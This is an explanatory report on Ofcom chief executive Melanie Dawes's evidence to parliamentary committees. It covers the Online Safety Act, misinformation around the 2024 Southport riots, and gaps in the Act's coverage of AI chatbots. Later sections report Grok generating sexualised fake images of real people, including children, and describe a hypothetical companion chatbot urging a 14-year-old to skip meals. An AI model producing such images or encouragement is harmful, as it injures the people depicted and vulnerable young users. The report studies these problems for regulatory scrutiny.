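# Melanie Dawes's evidence to Parliament on online safety, misinformation and AI

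## Dawes, Ofcom and what the Online Safety Act requires

Dame Melanie Dawes is the chief executive of Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Since October 2023 Ofcom has also been responsible for enforcing the Online Safety Act 2023 (the Act), which requires social networks, search engines and other online services to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of content harmful to children. Committees of both Houses of Parliament have asked Dawes whether the Act covers the false claims that spread online around the riots of summer 2024, whether it covers AI chatbots and AI-generated images, and whether Ofcom makes full use of its powers. Her answers matter because Ofcom writes the detailed rules under the Act and chooses which companies to pursue, though a court can overrule its interpretation of the Act.

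Dawes, an economist, took up the post in February 2020 after a civil service career that included the Treasury, HM Revenue and Customs and the Cabinet Office. Her last civil service job was permanent secretary, the most senior official, at the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government. Two of the MPs who later questioned her, Greg Clark and Kit Malthouse, had been ministers in that department while she worked there.

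Ofcom is two decades older than the Act. Parliament created it under a 2002 law. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP and former Ofcom employee, recalled that its first chair, Lord Currie, did not want it to regulate the internet, which he thought too controversial and too complex. She was opening the hearing on 20 May 2025 for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of Ofcom* (2025). Online safety is now one of four objectives that Dawes listed for peers in the Industry and Regulators Committee's *Regulators and growth* (2026), along with reliable internet and post, trusted media, and the supply of radio spectrum. She put Ofcom's staff at about 1,350 in October 2023, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), and at about 1,800 two years later, in the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Ofcom leadership* (2025).

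The companies that Ofcom regulates pay for it. Broadcasters and telecoms firms have done so for years, and Dawes told peers in October 2025 that online platforms would begin paying in the next financial year. Because these firms fund Ofcom and ministers do not decide its cases, it needs to answer to somebody else. Much of that scrutiny comes from select committees, which are standing cross-party groups of MPs or peers that examine a subject and call witnesses. Dawes told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in May 2025 that her hearing was "one of the main mechanisms of accountability". Ofcom also answers to the courts for its decisions on individual companies.

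At the same hearing, Malthouse asked about regulatory capture, the danger that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Dawes replied that few senior people moved between Ofcom and the industry, and that Ofcom takes enforcement decisions under tight governance, without her. This limits what a committee can learn from her, because she can explain Ofcom's policy and its view of the law but does not decide whether a particular platform has broken it.

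A week after Dawes appeared in October 2026, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee for culture and media, wrote to her about her answer on the broadcaster GB News. Dawes had told MPs that Ofcom "investigated" a programme, but it had carried out only an initial assessment. In the letter, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Work of Ofcom evidence session* (2026), Dinenage asked her to confirm the correction.

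### From risk assessment to court order

The general purpose of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, set out in section 1, is to make regulated internet services safer for people in the UK. Most of the duties apply to search services and to user-to-user services, where people can encounter content posted by other users. User-to-user services include social media, video-sharing and private messaging, according to Ofcom's *Online safety rules*. A separate part of the Act covers sites that publish their own pornography, and Dawes told MPs that their only duty is to use age checks to keep children out. Where a provider is based makes no difference if it has users in the UK.

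A company covered by the Act starts with a risk assessment of how likely its users are to encounter each kind of illegal content and what harm could follow. A new service has three months to do this, according to Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act*, and has to assess the risks again before making a significant change. Ofcom can reject a weak assessment. Dawes told the Communications and Digital Committee that Ofcom had done so "a couple of times with some of the biggest companies".

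The company must then act on what it found. Ofcom publishes codes of practice, which list measures that a service can adopt to meet its duties under the Act. One measure is hash-matching, in which software compares files with digital fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. A company that adopts the measures in a code counts as having met the relevant duty, a rule that lawyers and MPs call the safe harbour. A company may instead use its own measures if they meet the duty, but it must keep a record of them. Dawes and her critics disagree about whether the safe harbour lets companies leave known risks unaddressed.

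These requirements concern platforms' systems. Ofcom does not rule on individual posts, and Dawes told MPs in October 2023 that it would not order companies to remove them. Missing one illegal post therefore does not put a platform in breach, but a moderation system that regularly misses such posts may well.

Once the measures are in place, Ofcom supervises the companies. In May 2025 Dawes said the supervision teams had 60 to 70 people and dealt with about 50 companies that were either household names or small and risky. The teams' conversations with companies are confidential, which makes them hard for Parliament to judge. Dawes refused to tell MPs which companies Ofcom meets because, she said, publicity would have a chilling effect. By January 2026 she had softened her position a little. *UK's Ofcom wants to go public on progress with supervised big companies* (Hersey, 2026) reported that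 she told peers Ofcom was giving "deep thought" to how it might say more.

If supervision fails, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Online Safety Act compliance guide for providers of online services* (2024). In serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court for what the Act calls business disruption measures. These can require internet providers to block a site in the UK, as the law firm Reed Smith explains in *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

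These powers have so far proved weaker than they look on paper. Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, told the Lords in a letter of 6 October 2026 that Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, £135,000 between them. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, added that Ofcom cannot seek a blocking order merely because a company ignores a fine, since the court needs to see a continuing breach of the duties. Most of the early cases involved small services based overseas, so the fines to date hardly test his expectation that larger firms, which usually have assets in the UK, will pay more readily.

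### Illegal content, children and what Parliament left out

For adult users, the Act is mainly about illegal content, meaning content that amounts to a criminal offence the Act covers. Dawes told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Act lists more than 130 offences, including child grooming and the exchange of child sexual abuse material. Incitement to violence and racially or religiously aggravated hate speech also count.

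The duties towards children go further, because they also cover content that is lawful for adults to see. The clearest cases are pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, though Dawes pointed out that some of this, such as pro-suicide content, is illegal for everyone. A platform that allows such material and is likely to have children among its users must check ages by a highly effective method and give under-18s a different feed. It need not delete material that is lawful for adults. A video that glorifies starvation diets, for example, may stay up as long as the recommendation system does not show it to children.

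Content that may do harm but breaks no law is known as "legal but harmful". An earlier version of the bill would have made the largest services assess the risks of such content to adults and state how they dealt with it. The government removed those duties in late 2022, after objections about free speech. Dawes has consistently said that the choice was Parliament's. In May 2025 she gave misinformation, disinformation and hate speech below the criminal threshold as examples of what Parliament had left out. (Misinformation is false or misleading information that people spread without meaning to deceive; disinformation is spread with intent to deceive.) Some false information is still covered by a few specific crimes, among them foreign interference and the false communications offence, which a person commits by knowingly sending false information with intent to cause non-trivial harm. Most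 false claims online do not amount to either offence.

One part of the Act does affect lawful content for adults, through extra duties on "categorised services", which are those Ofcom places on a register. Whether a service is categorised depends on its functions and number of users, as the law firm Bristows explains in *The Safety Net* (2026), so most categorised services will be large. Ofcom will be able to make them publish transparency reports on topics it chooses. The biggest platforms will also have to apply their own terms and conditions. In October 2023 Dawes told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that this last duty was "quite a big step forward" on disinformation, because the big platforms all had rules against it and Ofcom could at last hold them to those rules.

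Three years later the step had not been taken. The thresholds became law in February 2025, and Ofcom then planned to publish the register in July 2026. Bristows' *The Online Safety Act*, describing the position in October 2026, says the extra duties should come into force during 2027. At every hearing up to October 2026, Dawes still lacked the tool she had described as the Act's main answer to lawful disinformation.

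### What was in force during the riots

The Act became law on 26 October 2023, but the duties on companies could not take effect until Ofcom's codes were in place. Parliament gave Ofcom 18 months to finish the main codes. Ofcom began consulting on the illegal content codes within two weeks of the Act becoming law and set out its final measures in December 2024.

On 29 July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, a town in north-west England. False claims about the attacker's identity spread online within hours, and riots followed in Southport and then in other towns and cities into August. No platform could have breached the illegal content duties or the children's duties during the riots, because the former took effect in March 2025 and the latter on 25 July 2025. The false communications offence was already in force, but it applies to the sender and places no duty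 on the platform.

This timing makes the later evidence harder to interpret. When MPs and peers asked Dawes what the Act would have done about Southport, nobody had yet applied it to a comparable event.

### The hearings

Dawes had set out her view of misinformation well before the riots. On 25 October 2023, the day before the bill became law, Clark's committee asked her whether existing regulators could cope with AI. She thought Ofcom broadly could, because its statutes regulate services and sectors, whatever technology runs them. Clark then asked about deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of real people. Dawes said Ofcom could act against broadcasters and was about to gain a duty concerning foreign interference in elections, but had no wider remit over misinformation or disinformation. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative member, raised a faked audio clip of Sir Keir Starmer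 and asked whether anyone in the country could order social media companies to take it down. Dawes said no. Clark asked why she was not seeking that power from the government, and she answered that any new rules against disinformation were for Parliament to decide.

In 2025 Dawes took the position that the Act does not name misinformation as a harm. MPs had heard the substance of this nine months before the Southport attack, so it was not an excuse devised afterwards.

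Before the riots, Dawes seems to have last given evidence in May 2024, for the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The future of news* (2024). She does not seem to have faced a committee again until May 2025. Mark Bunting, Ofcom's director for online safety strategy delivery, gave evidence on 29 April 2025 for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025). Three weeks later, Malthouse told Dawes that Ofcom had come across as "completely complacent", which she denied.

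Dawes returned on 6 May 2025 for the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2025), a session that opened with public service broadcasting. In September 2026, Griffiths, Bunting and the enforcement director Suzanne Cater gave Ofcom's evidence to the Lords inquiry into the Act without her. At the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) the following month, Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, gave the opening account of its progress and said that the organisation was moving from writing codes to securing compliance.

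| Date | Committee | Subject | Witnesses beside Dawes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2023 | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (Commons) | Governance of AI | Will Hayter, Competition and Markets Authority |
| 14 May 2024 | Communications and Digital Committee (Lords) | The future of news | Cristina Nicolotti Squires, Ofcom |
| 6 May 2025 | Culture, Media and Sport Committee (Commons) | The work of Ofcom | Lord Grade, then chair of Ofcom |
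| 20 May 2025 | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (Commons) | The work of Ofcom | Natalie Black, Ofcom |
| 14 October 2025 | Communications and Digital Committee (Lords) | Ofcom leadership, mainly online safety and media literacy | Mark Bunting, Ofcom |
| 27 January 2026 | Industry and Regulators Committee (Lords) | Regulators and growth | Heads of the competition and medicines regulators |
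| 20 October 2026 | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (Commons) | The work of Ofcom | Sir Ian Cheshire, chair of Ofcom |

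## Whether the Act could have curbed the Southport misinformation

By Dawes's account, the Act could have done little about the false claims that spread after the Southport attack, but rather more about the accompanying calls to violence. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 20 May 2025 that Ofcom's codes leave out misinformation because the Act does not name it as a harm. But she also told that committee and the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that platforms had left up illegal posts, including some that incited violence. In her view, this showed that those platforms lacked the systems the Act now requires.

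The rumour at the centre of the riots, that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker, filled social media, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom issues online safety warning to firms in wake of UK riots*. Onwurah called it "a huge driver" of the violence when she questioned Ofcom's Mark Bunting in April 2025. Bunting agreed that the Act does not deal with it, apart from what he called a small caveat for the false communications offence.

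Dawes's evidence about illegal posts rests largely on inquiries Ofcom made at the time. Silicon UK's *Ofcom Finds Online Posts Were Clearly Connected To UK Riots* reported that Ofcom had questioned many of the largest platforms from early August 2024. On 16 October Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, asked Dawes how Ofcom was assessing the spread of illegal content during disorder, according to MLex's *UK tech minister Kyle seeks updates on Online Safety Act implementation* (2024). She replied six days later in the *Letter from Dame Melanie Dawes to the Secretary of State* (2024).

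Dawes found that misinformation had spread "almost immediately" and that online posts had a "clear connection" with the violence (Euronews, 2024). Some accounts that shared false claims had more than 100,000 followers, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Dawes also wrote that most services had acted rapidly but that some responses were "uneven" (BBC News, *Ofcom: Clear link between online posts and violent disorder*).

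This is good evidence that some platforms coped better than others, but weaker evidence that the Act would have changed the outcome. Dawes blamed virality and recommendation algorithms for spreading divisive posts to millions of people, but many such posts are lawful. When Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, asked her about algorithms and echo chambers, she said that for adults the codes were more about whether illegal content was there at all. She also made a modest claim about what the Act would have done, writing that the draft codes would have given Ofcom "a firm base for urgent engagement with services". In other words, Ofcom could have pressed companies about their response, but that does not mean fewer people would have seen the rumours.

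### What the platforms and the minister said

Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, told Dawes in May 2025 that the platforms had "very clearly said no" when MPs asked whether they would have acted differently under the Act. Their answers to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 25 February had been more guarded. Chris Yiu of Meta said that the Act was about having good systems and following them, which Meta had tried to do throughout. Liz Jarvis, a Liberal Democrat, suggested he meant that the Act would have made no difference, and he neither accepted nor rejected this. Ali Law of TikTok was confident in the steps his company had taken. Wifredo Fernández of X said that the Act's approach to risk was consistent with X's own.

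The companies could reasonably argue that the Act would have changed little about their response, because they were already doing what it requires. Meta had removed 24,000 posts for breaking its rules on violence and incitement. TikTok had assigned more than 100 people to the problem and taken down tens of thousands of videos.

Evidence at the same hearing raised doubts about whether the platforms were doing enough. TikTok's search suggestions had offered users a wrong name for the attacker. The company learned of this on 30 July and stopped suggesting the name that evening, but didn't block it as a search result until the next day. Law said it should have been quicker. Darlington read out posts from paid accounts on X that said hotels in Peterborough and Gateshead were housing illegal immigrants. She said videos with the posts directed protesters there. Fernández could not say whether X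 had done anything about the posts.

Dawes told Darlington that Ofcom disagreed with the platforms. She said some companies had done a good job and others "did not do so well", but she did not say which. Parliament therefore cannot compare her assessment with what Meta, TikTok and X told it about themselves.

The government appeared to claim more for the Act than Ofcom did. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then a technology minister, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 29 April 2025 that the codes on illegal content and on children covered misinformation and disinformation. Bunting had said nearly the opposite earlier that morning. Talitha Rowland, the official accompanying Jones, made the argument more carefully. She said some misinformation is illegal because it incites violence or amounts to foreign interference, some is lawful but harmful to children, and some breaks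 rules that the largest platforms will have to apply consistently.

Ofcom accepts most of this, so the remaining dispute is about lawful falsehoods that adults see. Steve Race, a Labour MP, asked Jones whether the claim that the attacker was an asylum seeker would have been illegal. She did not answer directly, and later in the session accepted that the Act does not cover content that is legal but harmful. She also quoted Dawes's letter as proof that Ofcom thought the codes would have made "a material difference", which overstates the passage she quoted.

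The committee found in its July 2025 report that the Act would have made little difference to the misinformation. Dawes was more cautious by 14 October, when she told the Communications and Digital Committee that the Act would not have dealt with everything that went wrong in 2024. She had noticed witnesses' concern that Ofcom was overplaying the Act's likely effect, and said Ofcom did not want to do that. She still maintained that Ofcom could have acted on incitement.

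### Three posts under the Act

Suppose the Act is fully in force and three people post on a large social network in the hours after the attack. Amy has read that the attacker is a Muslim asylum seeker, believes it and posts it. Ben knows the claim is false and posts the same sentence to terrify Muslims who read it. Carl posts the address of a hotel that houses asylum seekers and tells people to burn it down that night.

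| Post | Is it illegal content? | What the illegal content duties require of the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Amy's sincere mistake | No, since she does not know that the claim is false | Nothing |
| Ben's deliberate lie | Probably, under the false communications offence | Take it down swiftly once aware of it, if there are reasonable grounds to infer what Ben knew and intended |
| Carl's call to attack the hotel | Yes, as incitement to violence | Use proportionate systems to stop people encountering it, limit how long it stays up, and take it down swiftly once aware of it |

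The platform has to do more in Carl's case than in Ben's because the Act's strictest duties apply to "priority" offences, such as provoking violence and stirring up racial hatred. When Parliament passed the Act, it left the false communications offence off that list. A platform has to consider the risk of such messages, but it does not have to run systems designed to stop users from seeing them in the first place.

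Amy's post might still trigger the Act's duties towards children if it also abused Muslims or incited hatred against them, but the claim about one man probably would not on its own. Bunting told MPs that the Act has no general provision treating misinformation as a harm to children.

Ben's case is difficult because his post is word for word the same as Amy's. The platform needs reasonable grounds to infer that he has committed the offence, including the required state of mind. It does not need the proof that a criminal court would want, nor does it have to "know for sure", as Jones said of Ofcom. But the text alone cannot supply reasonable grounds, so a moderator would have to find something else, such as an earlier post in which Ben admits that the story is invented.

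Section 179 of the Act also requires the sender to intend harm to the message's likely audience. If Ben wanted to send a mob after people who would never see his post, even a confession that he had lied might not be enough to convict him.

Bunting conceded that companies would not easily identify such messages. Ofcom has published guidance on the offence, but he said the offence was new and had produced little case law. Onwurah pointed out that one defendant had already been acquitted because intent is so hard to prove. Some platforms had told the committee that they did not understand what Ofcom wanted.

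The volume of posts makes all this harder. Fernández told MPs that X carries around 500 million posts a day, and no company can investigate what each author believed. If thousands of people like Amy copy Ben's lie in good faith, removing his post leaves theirs in place. The platform could delete every version, but that would remove a good deal of lawful speech, and the Act also requires companies to have particular regard to freedom of expression.

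Carl's intent is plain from his words. Real posts are often less explicit. The ones Darlington read out described who was staying in a hotel, but the words she quoted included no call to attack it. A moderator would have to judge them from the accompanying video and what was happening in the streets. Dawes thought a well-prepared company could do this kind of work better.

### Crisis response protocols

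Dawes's main remedy was the crisis response protocol, a platform's plan for handling a surge of illegal content during an emergency. The company assembles a team, looks for specific dangers such as footage of the attack or incitement to violence, and keeps in touch with the police and the government. Dawes told MPs in May 2025 that companies that had protocols and activated them in 2024 "did a much better job". Ofcom then proposed requiring large sites to have one. This was still a proposal in October 2025, and Dawes hoped to conclude it and other new measures by the following summer.

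Dawes based her case for crisis protocols on a comparison between companies, but she gave no names or figures. Companies with a protocol may also have had more moderators and better contacts with the police, so the protocol itself may not explain why they did better. Having one is evidently not enough, since Meta, TikTok and X all told MPs that they had crisis protocols running during the riots, and Darlington found the posts about hotels on X.

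Moderators following a protocol still have to work out what is true. Yiu and Law both said the facts had been hard to establish as events unfolded, and a false name is hard to remove when nobody can yet confirm the real one. Law added that some of the activity on TikTok had been co-ordinated elsewhere. Darlington told Bunting that much of the organising had happened on smaller platforms, which a rule for large sites would not cover.

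In October 2025, Lord Holmes of Richmond raised an objection peers had heard, that the protocols would have had no impact after Southport. Dawes replied that they would make a difference, though they could never completely offset how people behave online after an attack. With the measures in place, she said, Ofcom could have rung the companies and confirmed that their crisis systems were running and looking for illegal content.

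Ofcom had made calls of this kind less than two weeks earlier, after the attack on the Heaton Park synagogue in Manchester. The illegal content duties were in force by then. Dawes said that some platforms had carried illegal content and that Ofcom was still finding out whether protocols had helped. Baroness Keeley, who chaired the committee, thought the surge of antisemitic replies, mostly on X, already showed that moderation was inadequate.

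Unrest in Belfast brought another test in June 2026. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding civil unrest in Belfast* (2026) warned companies that people might use their services to stir up hatred and provoke violence.

### Platforms' own rules

The Act's most direct means of addressing a lawful falsehood like Amy's is the future duty on categorised services to apply their own terms and conditions. On 6 May 2025, Hinds asked Dawes whether Ofcom's lawyers believed it could hold platforms to their terms on misinformation in particular, and she said yes. She explained shortly afterwards that the Act does not require a platform to have any policy on misinformation, so there is "nothing to stop a platform changing their terms and conditions in response".

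In January 2025 Meta relaxed its restrictions on what users could say about subjects such as immigration and gender. Yiu told MPs that Meta had been suppressing some debates too aggressively. Jones said that the Act overrides a company's terms. That is true of illegal content, but the Act gives Ofcom no power to stop a company from allowing more lawful content.

The duty would also require more of some platforms than others. TikTok bans misinformation that could cause significant harm to individuals or society, so Ofcom could ask why it had left Amy's claim up. X relies mainly on community notes, corrections that volunteers write and rate, and Fernández said the company could not add or remove them itself. Ofcom would therefore have much less to enforce against X, which gives companies that want fewer obligations under the duty a reason to promise less.

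### The advisory committee and foreign interference

The Act mentions misinformation by name where it requires Ofcom to set up an advisory committee on the subject. The committee first met in May 2025, chaired by Lord Allan, a member of Ofcom's board. By then Ofcom had dropped "misinformation" and "disinformation" from the committee's working title and was calling it the information advisory committee.

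Adam Thompson, a Labour MP, asked Dawes why the committee had a new name. She said that the name was slightly broader and would "stand the test of time a bit better", and that misinformation and disinformation remained the committee's primary function. Bunting had also said it was convenient not to have to repeat both words. The statutory name has not changed, and the new one probably matters less than MPs feared. The more serious limit is that the committee only advises Ofcom, for example on how to use Ofcom's power to demand transparency reports, and cannot require platforms to do anything.

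Foreign interference is a priority offence, so platforms have to take active steps against it. That could make it more useful than the false communications offence against organised disinformation, but it requires a link to a foreign power, and Dawes described its threshold as high in a February 2026 letter to the Foreign Affairs Committee. A platform may be able to see that a group of accounts is acting together without knowing who directs them. Even if a foreign state had invented the story that Amy believed, she would not commit the offence by repeating it.

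### A year after the duties took effect

In March 2026, at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026), Onwurah asked X, TikTok, Meta and Google whether they carried more or less misinformation than a year earlier. None gave a figure. Fernández and Rebecca Stimson of Meta said it depended on the definition, and Law said he would have to check. Zoe Darmé of Google said the company's AI products had become more accurate.

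The companies did describe some changes. TikTok had assembled a crisis response team for the occasion in 2024 and now had a dedicated one, but Law did not attribute the change to the Act. Stimson said that Meta had been responding to the Act's codes and its requirements on illegal content. None of this shows whether people in Britain were seeing fewer false claims. Onwurah told the companies that further legislation would be needed if they could not make their products safe.

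## Whether the Act covers AI-generated content and chatbots

Dawes has said that the Act treats AI-generated content like any other content and covers many chatbots, though she told peers in October 2025 that it would not cover some. In February 2026 Ofcom published an explanation of the law that showed a wider gap in coverage than her answer had suggested, and in April Parliament gave ministers a power to close part of it.

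### Regulating services rather than technology

Dawes does not think Ofcom should regulate AI as a technology. At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's hearing on 20 May 2025, Onwurah reminded her that she had told the previous committee Ofcom could manage its existing work on AI but would have problems if it had to do more. Dawes replied that nobody was asking it to do more on AI specifically. She said that rules for a technology soon go out of date, and that regulating AI would be "a bit like regulating electricity 100 or 150 years ago" because AI was too broad and affected the whole economy.

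Dawes's colleague Natalie Black, who leads Ofcom's work on AI, had just said that Ofcom's approach was technology-neutral, so it could concentrate on outcomes for consumers and the market, whatever technology produced them.

The electricity comparison is a good argument against putting Ofcom in charge of AI across the economy. It is less useful for chatbots, because MPs and peers were mostly worried about particular products, and a government can set safety rules for kettles without regulating electricity.

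Because the Act is technology-neutral, its limits also apply to AI-generated content. Onwurah put it to Dawes that the Act does not cover misinformation aimed at adults even when ChatGPT or another AI system generates it, and Dawes answered "Yes". If Amy, who sincerely believed the Southport rumour, had used a chatbot to write her post, the platform would still have had no duty to remove it.

The false communications offence would rarely apply to a rumour that the chatbot itself had generated. For content from a bot, section 192 of the Act requires a platform to consider the state of mind of whoever controls the bot, and a company whose chatbot gets an attacker's name wrong does not usually know that the name is false.

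However, illegal content is still illegal when it is made with AI. Lauren Sullivan, a Labour MP, asked Dawes about AI-generated images that show religions in a negative light. Dawes said they could be illegal, for example if they incited violence. She also said Ofcom had recently opened an investigation into a "nudify" app, which uses AI to make fake nude pictures of real people.

The Communications and Digital Committee discussed chatbots at more length on 14 October 2025. Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer, referred to "horrific cases" involving children and chatbots in Britain and the United States, and asked whether Ofcom could keep pace. Dawes said that many of the new chatbots came from companies Ofcom already regulated. The Act covered these, she said, because it applied whether a machine or a human ran them. Ofcom was also regulating ChatGPT as a search service. But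 she doubted that the Act would "pick up every self-standing chatbot", and said that some services Ofcom would want covered would fall outside it.

Owen then asked whether this approach could last. Dawes said she would be "very surprised" if Parliament did not amend the Act at some point, because nobody could write a law in 2023 that would stay perfect for even ten years. She said Ofcom would tell the government where it could not act, but she was reluctant to publish any proposals.

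Dawes also thinks AI can help detect illegal content. Ofcom was then consulting on a measure that would make some services assess automated detection tools, and use them if they were accurate and effective. She told the peers that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had made such tools much better, and that the tools would not have met Ofcom's standard a couple of years earlier. Bunting was more cautious about the tools companies already use. He said Ofcom had little information about their accuracy, so they might be missing illegal posts or removing lawful ones without anyone noticing.

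### Four cases under the Act's definitions

The Act never mentions chatbots as a category. Whether it covers one depends on what the chatbot can do, as Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February. A chatbot escapes the Act altogether if it meets all three of these conditions:

- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers;
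- it cannot generate pornography.

A chatbot that fails any of the conditions comes under the Act, but much of what it produces may still fall outside it. Four people's use of AI illustrates what the Act does and does not cover.

Dan makes an AI image of his local mosque in flames, adds a caption urging people to burn it down, and posts it on a social network. Priya asks a chatbot where she can buy cocaine, and it searches several websites and links to a seller. Tom finds a photograph of a woman on a social network and asks the network's own chatbot to make her appear undressed, and it posts the altered image in a public reply. Lily, who is 14, talks every night to a companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend, and its replies encourage her to skip meals.

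| Case | Does the Act cover the content? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dan's AI image on a social network | Yes, as content that a user shares | Keeping the image to himself |
| Priya's chatbot that searches the web | Yes, as search content | An answer that the chatbot produces without searching |
| Tom's chatbot built into a social network | Yes, because other users can see the reply | Making the same request in a private chat with the bot |
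| Lily's standalone companion chatbot | No | A function for sharing its replies with other users |

Dan's case is the simplest. *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms*, by the law firm Katten, says that the Act treats an AI image in a post exactly as it treats one that a person made. The network where Dan posts his image of the mosque therefore has the same duties as it would if he had drawn it by hand. The company whose software made the image has none of these duties if the software meets Ofcom's three conditions.

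Priya's case shows a limit to what Dawes told peers about ChatGPT. Ofcom regulates ChatGPT, but not every answer it gives. The duties on illegal content cover the link to the drug dealer. But if Priya then asks the chatbot for a picture and it makes one without searching the web, Ofcom says the picture is generally outside the Act.

Dawes was right that the Act can cover a chatbot on a service Ofcom already regulates, but she left out private use. If Tom asks for the picture in a one-to-one chat, and the bot neither searches the web nor shares the result, the duties on illegal content do not cover the picture. If it is pornographic, the separate rules on age checks may apply, but they exist to keep children from seeing it and do not protect the woman in the photograph.

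Lily's case is the most troubling. If another user had posted the same advice on a social network, the network would have had to keep it out of her feed because it promotes eating disorders, but the companion app has no such duty. The app would come partly under the Act if it let users share their conversations, so a company can avoid most of the Act by leaving that function out.

Many children may be in a position like Lily's. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published in November, found that two thirds of adults also use chatbots, and that both children and adults were turning to them for companionship. Those figures include chatbots that the Act covers, so they don't show how many children use an unregulated one.

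### Whether the Act already covered generative AI

MPs had heard about this gap six months before Dawes described it to the Lords. On 29 April 2025 Allison Gardner, a Labour member of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Bunting how Ofcom was responding to generative AI, software that produces text, images or video on request. Bunting said that the Act covered illegal AI-generated content, but that the legal position was "not entirely clear" for some technologies. He said the Act covered chatbots and character services, for example, in some circumstances but not all. He thought it probably did not cover merely chatting with a chatbot.

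In July 2025 the committee asked the government to legislate for generative AI platforms. The government replied in October that the Act already covered generative AI. Onwurah said that ministers and Ofcom had given conflicting evidence.

She was right, although part of the conflict came from the term "generative AI", which can mean either the content or the product that makes it. The committee had asked about platforms. The government's reply is correct for Dan's image once he posts it, but not for Lily's companion app.

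Ofcom's evidence was consistent, but it became firmer between April 2025, when Bunting said "probably", and February 2026, when Ofcom listed the conditions. The Act's definitions did not change between those dates. If Ofcom had given MPs that list in 2025, ministers would have found it harder to reply that the Act was enough.

The government soon changed its position. On 3 December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots.

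### Grok and the investigation of X

The gap became a practical problem in January 2026. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available both within the social network X and as a separate service. Reports emerged that people were using Grok's account on X to make and share sexualised fake images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risk of such images spreading, done enough to reduce that risk, and taken the images down quickly.

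Ofcom could do this because Grok's replies on X are visible to other users, as in Tom's case. In the February statement, Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" on the separate Grok service because of the way the Act applies to chatbots. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. Dawes wrote to the Commons Education Committee about Grok that month.

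From 6 February 2026 it was a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. A user who asked the separate Grok service for such an image could be committing an offence, but the Act's duties on illegal content did not require the service to refuse.

Nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. On 14 October 2026 it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had discovered that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes reach pornography on X. X fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making a finding. The repair is evidence that investigations can change a platform, but Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, so fixing it doesn't show that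 the problem with Grok has been solved.

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom had disclosed new restrictions on Grok. It also cited Reuters findings that the chatbot was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article gave no date for those findings, so they do not establish whether the latest restrictions work.

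Six days later, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee held a hearing at which it planned to ask whether the Act and Ofcom could keep up with AI. Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, raised Grok in his opening answer. He named X among the companies that had changed their behaviour, and said Ofcom had not known what Grok did before investigating it. He added that Ofcom might ask the government for more powers where it reached the limits of the Act. Dawes had been more guarded when she spoke to peers a year earlier.

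### The power to bring chatbots under the Act

Sir Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced in early 2026 that the government would amend the Crime and Policing Bill, already before Parliament, so that ministers could place duties on chatbots the Act did not cover.

On 18 March the House of Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain kinds of content, according to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. RPC expected the government to resist this in the Commons because it preferred to extend the Online Safety Act.

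The government's power became law on 29 April, when the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent, just over six months after Dawes had told peers to expect amendments. Section 248 took effect immediately and added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The new section lets the technology secretary amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content or from people using AI services to commit or assist priority offences.

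The regulations could make chatbot companies assess risks and take down illegal material, as social networks already must. They could also require companies to report AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and let Ofcom demand information from them and fine them. Ministers could apply all this to services based abroad. That would fill the gap Ofcom described in February for the separate Grok service.

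Lily might gain much less. The regulations could deal with a companion chatbot that encouraged someone to kill themselves, because that is a crime. But encouraging a girl to skip meals may well be lawful, and section 216A does not cover lawful content merely because it harms children. A second law from the same month, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, may help. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood expected ministers to use powers from both Acts to tighten the rules on AI, with particular attention to children.

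The new power does not cover lawful misinformation either, so Dawes's one-word answer to Onwurah in May 2025 would still be correct even if ministers used section 216A to its full extent.

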